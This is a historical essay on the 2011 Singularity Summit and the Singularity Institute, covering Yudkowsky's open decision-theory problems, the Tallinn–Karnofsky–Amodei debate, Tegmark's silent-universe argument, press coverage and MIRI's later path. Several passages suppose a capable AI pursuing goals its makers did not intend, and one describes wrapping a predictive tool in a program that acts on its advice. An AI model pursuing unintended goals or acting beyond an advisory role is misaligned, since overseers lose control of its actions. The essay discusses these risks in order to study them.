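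Yudkowsky also wanted to extend Solomonoff induction to richer systems of logic. The method's hypotheses are all ordinary programs, so an AI using it could not seriously consider a universe containing a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that solves problems no ordinary program can. A reader dismissed the extension as a nonessential extra. It does look like the least urgent item, since nobody has found any sign that such machines are possible.

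One problem on the list, concerning what a Friendly AI should want, was how to get a utility function from a psychologically realistic model of how a human being decides. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no set of numbers fits, because tea would have to score higher than itself. People also make mistakes. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may want cigarettes, or may want to stop but lack the willpower, and the purchases would look the same in both cases.

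Readers pointed out that economists already infer preferences from choices. Muehlhauser answered in *So You Want to Save the World* that these methods cover only narrow ranges of preference, such as those needed for a particular piece of decision software. A deeper difficulty, as in the smoker's case, is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal which choices are errors. Companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. The ratings give the models a usable target but don't recover anyone's utility function, and the problem as Yudkowsky put it is still open.

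### Playing against a copy

The last of these problems, combining causal with mathematical inference, puzzled several readers. Suppose two calculators in different cities are each about to multiply 357 by 469. Once the first displays 167,433, anyone can predict what the second will display, although neither affects the other. This is true even for someone who knows exactly how both were built but hasn't done the multiplication, because not knowing the product leaves them unsure of both results. To represent this connection, a diagram of physical causes also needs an entry for the result of the calculation itself.

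The distinction matters when an AI deals with a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers here are examples, and higher is better.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | Agent 2, copy 2 | Agent 0, copy 3 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 3, copy 0 | Agent 1, copy 1 |

An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed will defect. If p is its estimate of the chance that the copy cooperates, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

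If the agent recognises that both choices come from a single computation, like the calculators' answers, it can rule out the cells in which the players choose differently. Either both players get 2 or both get 1, so the agent cooperates.

A forum reader claimed that an ordinary utility maximiser would do this anyway. It would compare its expected utility given that it defects and given that it cooperates, notice that its clone will do the same in either case, and cooperate. That is true if the maximiser follows evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about everything else. But an ordinary utility maximiser could also follow causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, and the claim is then wrong because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's. *Anthropic decision theory* confirms that the two theories disagree on whether identical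 copies can use the fact that they decide alike.

Evidential decision theory also has problems. If a gene causes both cancer and a liking for chewing gum, and gum itself is harmless, an evidential reasoner may avoid gum because chewing it would be evidence of having the gene, even though avoiding it doesn't reduce the risk of cancer. In 2010, Yudkowsky had proposed a third theory, timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it is running. Such an agent treats its choice as also determining what its copy does, but not as affecting whether it has the gene.

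Cooperation is also harder to justify when the players are not exact copies. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, an evidential reasoner expects 2q from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting, so it cooperates only when q is above 75 percent. To apply this rule, an agent has to know how closely the choices of two different programs are connected, and there was no general method for working that out.

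Yudkowsky presented a partial answer in October 2013. The talk's abstract, in *Cambridge Meetup*, describes a formal version of the writer Douglas Hofstadter's idea that ideally rational players can cooperate because their choices are logically connected. Each program reads the other's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, the obstacle to self-trust, makes cooperation possible here despite the apparent circularity. If it were provable that both programs cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate. The proof system can prove that conditional, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate. A program that simply defects gains nothing, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

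The result holds only for programs that other programs can read and prove things about, and today's large neural networks are not programs of this kind. Researchers have since described idealised learning agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings and cooperate with agents running similar algorithms.

A reader of Muehlhauser's survey described how an agent that reasons about itself can go wrong when choosing between $5 and $10. The agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, concludes that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5.

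In *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky used a more everyday test, asking whether someone who could specify exactly what a very powerful agent wants could get it to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate".

### Doubts about the framework

All this assumed that a dangerous AI would resemble the agents in Yudkowsky's problems. Five months before the Summit, Tallinn had defended that assumption on the phone against Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a paraphrase of the call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn edited, followed by their emails.

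Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared himself to a terminally ill man trying whatever might work. He also compared the institute's research to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply at all to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different, and that the steps meant to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought that people who know nothing about bombs have little to offer the bomb squad.

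Tallinn answered that human intelligence had transformed the planet in 100,000 years, so machines as far above people as people are above insects would surely transform it again. He thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who said the institute's work could not be useful. His argument is a good one for the importance of advanced AI, but it doesn't show that early work on the problem would be useful, and Amodei had asked whether these particular concepts would fit advanced AI.

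In the emails, Karnofsky suggested that a powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Its program would only predict the results of a proposed action and print them. Tallinn accepted that such a system was possible but thought it unstable, because someone would only have to add a simple "master" program that queries the system for the best action and then carries it out. Karnofsky thought adding such a program would be neither easy nor tempting.

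Tallinn was right on this point. Language models began as text predictors, and within months of ChatGPT's release programmers were running them in loops that let them choose and take actions. Karnofsky also doubted that an AI could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. He expected that people would first need a fundamental understanding of intelligence, but developers built language models without one.

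Amodei's doubt has held up better. Today's models have no utility function written into them, and nobody proves that their successors are safe, so the difficulty with Löb's theorem hardly affects how companies build them. The broader worry that a capable system will pursue something its makers did not intend still applies to these models, because it does not depend on explicit utility functions or safety proofs.

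### Tallinn's appeal to the audience

At the Summit, Tallinn talked about motives and left the mathematics to Yudkowsky. He divided people's concerns into three groups, the "trichotomy" of his title: themselves, the society around them and the society of the future. People who work for the approval of present society, he suggested, may do little for the future one. He advised people to think like prudent investors and look for important problems that few others appreciated. He found the most such problems among existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future.

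Tallinn's main example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. Tallinn concluded that an individual rather than society had decided the course of history that night, and that small groups with powerful technologies would increasingly do the same. He had some experience of this from helping to develop Skype, which carried 13 percent of the world's international calls in 2010.

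Forum readers disputed the story. Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors, and Russia's mission to the United Nations has said that retaliation required confirmation from several sources. If so, other people would have had a chance to catch the error. One reader countered that Soviet leaders were expecting an American attack that autumn and might have ignored the procedure. In 1995, a similar false alarm, caused by a research rocket, did reach President Boris Yeltsin, who did not order a launch.

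Even if Petrov was only one of several checks, his decision removed one chance of a catastrophe, which is enough to show that an individual can matter. It is weaker support for the claim that society handles such risks badly, because society built those checks. Petrov also helped by declining to act, whereas Tallinn worried that a small group would build a dangerous AI.

Tallinn asked the audience to donate, do research or spread the word, and suggested the name "CL3 Generation" for people who took up the third concern. At a dinner afterwards, people discussed what the C stood for. Readers who admired the talk disliked the label because the number implied that anyone at "level 2" was inferior, and Tallinn had to keep saying that the other levels were fine. It reminded one reader of Scientology's ranks. Another had wanted to send the talk to Bill Gates, but then wondered how Gates would react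 to being told that he was chasing status. These readers preferred the three concerns without the ranking.

### Tegmark's silent universe

Tegmark drew a similar lesson from astronomy. The observable universe contains an immense number of planets, yet astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. Somewhere between lifeless chemistry and an interstellar civilisation, there is probably at least one step that almost never succeeds. It matters a great deal whether humanity has already passed that step or still faces it.

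Made-up figures can illustrate the argument. If there are 10²⁰ suitable planets and one in a hundred produces a technological civilisation, there have been 10¹⁸ such civilisations. If none has spread visibly among the stars, the chance of a civilisation doing so must be around one in 10¹⁸ or less, and humanity has almost no chance. If instead only one planet in 10²⁰ produces a technological civilisation, the absence of visible civilisations needs no further explanation, and humanity may still be able to spread. Some who accept the argument therefore hope to find no life on Mars, because a second, independent origin of life in the same solar system would suggest that the early steps are easy and the hard one is still to come.

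Humanity's success at the early steps is almost no evidence of how hard they were, because anyone able to ask the question must have passed them. Reasoning from there raises Yudkowsky's anthropic problem again. The philosopher Katja Grace argued in 2010 that the self-indication assumption makes a hard step ahead more likely, since it gives more weight to universes in which many planets reach our stage. The silence may also have a more ordinary explanation, such as that civilisations stay at home or that telescopes cannot detect them.

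Tegmark had written in 2007 that the laws of physics permit minds far more advanced than ours, but that such minds probably arise only when an evolved species chooses to build them. If humans are alone in the universe, then whether such minds ever exist probably depends on us.

### The workshop on brain emulation

After the Summit, the institute held a two-day workshop on whether humanity should speed up the development of whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer copy of a particular brain. Emulations of careful people might be safer than an AI designed from scratch, and they could think about Friendly AI much faster than the people they were copied from. But the same research might first produce brain-inspired AI, which borrows some of the brain's workings without copying anyone's values.

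The group pooled its members' estimates and gave a roughly 14 percent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. The figure comes from an online discussion in which readers quoted the report by Anna Salamon and Muehlhauser. Participants' best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation, though they warned that their method had many shortcomings. Their deciding reason was that faster work on emulation would probably bring every kind of machine superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

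Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 30 percent if emulation comes first and 5 percent if brain-inspired AI does. Extra research on emulation makes AI from scratch less likely to come first. That is an improvement only if more than 36 percent of the lost probability goes to emulation, since 0.36 × 30 + 0.64 × 5 = 14, the percent chance of a good outcome if AI from scratch comes first. Any harm from the earlier date would raise the required share.

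Wei Dai, a programmer who had worked on decision theory, objected that the argument about time counted equally against speeding up AI built from scratch. Muehlhauser agreed and said the institute had already recommended against that. Dai then questioned whether anyone could advance Friendly AI without also advancing dangerous AI. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help both equally, and he thought emulation offered more room for safe research.

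The institute shared some of this fear. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser (2012) asked for two months of Yudkowsky's time and $40,000 for other researchers to write the problems up formally. But he wanted much of the research agenda kept secret, as the DNA of an engineered virus would be.

Dai also thought 14 percent was too high, unless the group had counted partial successes such as a universe filled with mindless pleasure. He was more hopeful about emulation coming first, because whoever led it would have no urgent reason to build an AI and could spend many subjective years on the problem. Another reader replied that rival AI developers would get the same extra years unless the cautious group controlled most of the emulations.

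Instead, AI that owes little to brain scans has advanced faster than brain emulation. Hundreds of millions of people were already using such AI by 2024, when neuroscientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

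## How the conference was received and what came of it

Most reporters who covered the Summit left out the danger that worried its organisers. The organisers were partly responsible, because only three of the 25 speakers made catastrophic risk their main subject, and Yudkowsky's talk was a list of technical problems that few journalists could have turned into a story.

### What reporters picked out

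The most detailed press account, *The future cometh*, opens by asking whether sentient AI will replace humanity, but never returns to this question. Its second part is mostly about consciousness and copying minds into machines. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on such copying and did not speak that year, gets four paragraphs. Yudkowsky gets two sentences, and Tallinn and Tegmark none. PhysOrg's reporter thought the filmmaker Jason Silva excited the crowd most. He told PhysOrg that having a Summit "gives legitimacy to these ideas", which might otherwise look like the fringe of academia, but that the organisers needed to present them more attractively.

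The blogger behind Technoverse Blog attended, enjoyed the summit and came away wanting a rest from the word "exponential". The post includes jokes or remarks from a dozen speakers, and the most frequent subject is living longer. Wolfram was sure that people would eventually repair their biology well enough to live indefinitely. Itskov expected them to choose between bodies. Badylak showed that doctors could regrow muscle and an oesophagus in patients, and Shermer, who spoke next, said that an amputee growing a new limb would persuade him that God exists. The blogger thought Tallinn's talk was the best presented of the weekend and praised its message about helping humanity, but did not say what humanity needed help with. The post does not mention Yudkowsky. The only reader who commented predicted that greed and environmental damage would cause human extinction.

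Other writers each covered one part of the programme. The Street's report was about Thiel. A blogger who posted three of the videos in December, in *Jason Silva, Christof Koch, Jaan Tallinn* (2011), defined the Singularity as the moment when machines become conscious. None of the three schools described earlier uses that definition, and it obscures the institute's concern, because a machine could pursue a harmful goal very capably without being conscious.

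The fullest friendly coverage came from sites close to the movement. Singularity Hub summarised most of the talks with enthusiasm, and KurzweilAI, Kurzweil's own site, presented the weekend as a contest between optimists and pessimists. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) lists both sites among those where the Institute would keep publishing its own articles, so their approval is poor evidence of what outsiders thought. PhysOrg and Technoverse Blog were more independent, though both writers plainly liked the event.

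### What the institute wanted from it

Publicity was one of the institute's aims. In the plan, Vassar wrote that the Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and coverage from *Time*, NPR and *The New York Times*. He also quoted an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on how seriously Silicon Valley took these ideas. In the essay, Lanier attacked the ideas and compared the movement to a new religion.

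The Summit was "beginning to yield a profit", and the Singularity Institute hoped to find corporate sponsors and to expand abroad if it could do so without a loss. The Institute also wanted lines of credit, because salaries and hall rentals kept leaving it short of cash.

The plan contains no accounts, and its round figure of 1,000 is the best guide to attendance in 2011. The Forbes writer Courtney Boyd Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported that the 2009 Summit, held in the same building, drew more than 800 people and that a weekend ticket cost $498. If everyone had paid full price, ticket sales would have been about $400,000 for that audience and about $500,000 for an audience of 1,000. The real takings were probably lower, since speakers and reporters seldom pay. The institute also had to cover the cost of the event out of them.

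The institute wanted to raise an extra $500,000 a year to hire two more researchers, offer prizes for solving important problems and run a summer programme for mathematically gifted students. Even a sold-out Summit would have covered only part of this. Donors could give more. Tallinn offered at the Summit to match $100,000 of donations, according to Technoverse Blog, so the institute stood to receive as much as $200,000.

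The third aim was recruitment. According to the plan, the Summit only "sometimes" attracted top researchers, and the three people named in it had all been speakers. One was the philosopher David Chalmers, who spoke in 2009 and published a long paper on the Singularity the following year. The institute seems to have won more of its supporters online. It ran LessWrong, a forum that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and had more than 100,000 visitors a month. Yudkowsky was also writing a Harry Potter fan fiction novel in which Harry reasons like a scientist. Muehlhauser credited it with a fifth to a quarter of the money raised in the institute's summer appeal that year.

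### The reaction on LessWrong

Several LessWrong readers praised Tallinn's talk. One, who worked for the institute, called it his favourite, and another joked that this was because Tallinn paid much of his salary. Tallinn had said in the talk that LessWrong was the main influence on his views, so some of the praise came from people who had helped persuade him.

Forum readers were harder on how Yudkowsky's talk was presented. The video was too blurry for viewers to read the slides, and a reader, not the institute, had posted the link on the forum. Someone asked for the slides, noting that speakers normally share them, and Muehlhauser got Yudkowsky's permission to post them. Another reader linked to an unflattering comment on Yudkowsky's delivery and complained that fans had marked critical comments under the video as spam.

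One participant said that far more people seemed to believe a Singularity was possible, or even likely, than thought they should do anything about it, and he wondered what made the few different. The question mattered to the organisers because a conference could easily convince more people that a Singularity was possible without convincing more of them that they should act.

In November the institute made Muehlhauser its executive director. Vassar stayed on as president without a salary and started a medical company. Within hours Muehlhauser invited questions on LessWrong, and a user called quartz asked how he would deal with the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Muehlhauser replied on 10 December in a video whose transcript, *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, appeared under his forum name, lukeprog (2011).

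He took the question to be about academic journals. In March he had argued that the institute should publish in them to gain credibility and to help other researchers understand the problems it worked on. He had since changed his mind. He said more people read blog posts, and most of the work on a journal article comes after the important ideas are on paper. He also said that reviewers dislike anything that sounds strange, and that publication takes between four months and two years.

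Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help solve a hard problem on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers was confident that they had solved it. Muehlhauser thought that LessWrong had made progress on decision theory in much the same way. The comparison only partly supports him, because the Polymath group found its proof quickly and in public but then wrote it up and published it in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most demanding mathematics journals.

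Quartz explained that he had meant something else: he wanted to see, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI as good as the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser liked the idea, so long as the book did not teach anyone to build a dangerous AI. He estimated that the institute had enough finished ideas for 30 to 40 papers but nobody to write them. Asked what a mathematician as good as Terence Tao could work on, he listed several problems but had no full written explanation of them. Two months after the conference, the institute's recommended introduction to these problems was a blurry video of Yudkowsky's Summit talk.

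In the highest-rated direct reply, a commenter said the post missed the point and asked, if the institute was solving important problems in mathematics and computer science, "where is the progress?" lukeprog agreed that the institute would keep looking unrigorous until it published more. He added that he had been fitting his own writing around other duties, including helping with the Summit.

The institute needed to show results to attract money and researchers, but it considered some of its results too dangerous to release, and outsiders could not tell whether it was withholding results or had none. A reader proposed that it do rigorous work on harmless topics as a sign of the quality of its other work. One of the longest threads in the discussion concerned the staff's habit of writing "at Singularity Institute" without "the". A reader rated this as two-to-one evidence of a scam, which would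 raise an initial estimate of 1 percent to about 2 percent.

The institute published more in the following years, including workshop papers at a major AI conference and, in 2020, an article on decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Quartz's 15 years ended in late 2026. Textbooks on AI safety exist, but there is still no settled mathematical theory of Friendly AI for them to cover.

### The end of the Summits

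The next Summit took place in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012, with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker among the speakers. Muehlhauser also spoke, and was blunter about risk than most reports of the 2011 event had been. Although its headline was about living forever, Mic's *Human Immortality* reported that he conceded artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was unlikely to suit humanity's goals. He said that saving the world would take new mathematics.

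It was the last Summit the institute ran. In December 2012, sixteen months after planning to expand the conference, the institute sold it to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded. The sale included the institute's web address and the name "Singularity Institute", and in January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singularity University later held its own summits in several countries, largely for business audiences.

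Selling the conference fitted the institute's wish to concentrate on research. The institute's 2011 plan had already proposed moving its rationality training to a separate organisation, which opened in 2012 as the Center for Applied Rationality. The conference, with talks on regenerative medicine, robot swarms and economic growth, was also an indirect way to find mathematicians, and helping to run it took time from the director's research.

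Yudkowsky had founded MIRI in 2000 to speed AI up, but by the time of the Summit it hoped to make AI safe by solving the theory first. It then spent most of a decade on mathematics, and its leaders lost confidence in the results. In 2020 they announced that the main line of research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI reported that it had turned towards policy and public communication, and called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

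### Tallinn, Tegmark and Amodei

Tallinn became one of the field's most important funders. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute with others, and Tegmark has led it since. The institute gave out some of the first research grants for AI safety in 2015, using money from Elon Musk. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the laboratories did not do so.

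Amodei told Tallinn in 2011 that the institute's ideas were too vague to be useful. He went to work on AI directly, joining OpenAI in 2016 and leaving to start Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million. By then researchers had large language models to study, and Tallinn was funding both Amodei's approach and the institute's.

Karnofsky, the third person on that call, published a long critique of the institute in 2012 and advised against donating to it. He later helped lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that awarded MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Each grant was several times the most a Summit could have earned from tickets.

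None of the surviving accounts credits the 2011 Summit with any of this. Tallinn was already defending the institute's work in May 2011, months before the Summit. Price has traced the Cambridge centre to a taxi ride that he and Tallinn shared in Copenhagen that summer, during which Tallinn talked about his chances of dying because of AI. Tegmark had been writing about minds more advanced than ours since at least 2007. The Summit gave Tallinn and Tegmark a large audience, and it may have strengthened ties among people who later worked together, but nobody seems to have recorded a meeting there that led to a new organisation.

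The evidence that the Summit changed something is much stronger for 2010 than for 2011. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who both spoke in 2010, were starting the AI company DeepMind and needed an investor willing to back a very long project. Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess at a party connected with the event, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. Google bought the company in 2014.
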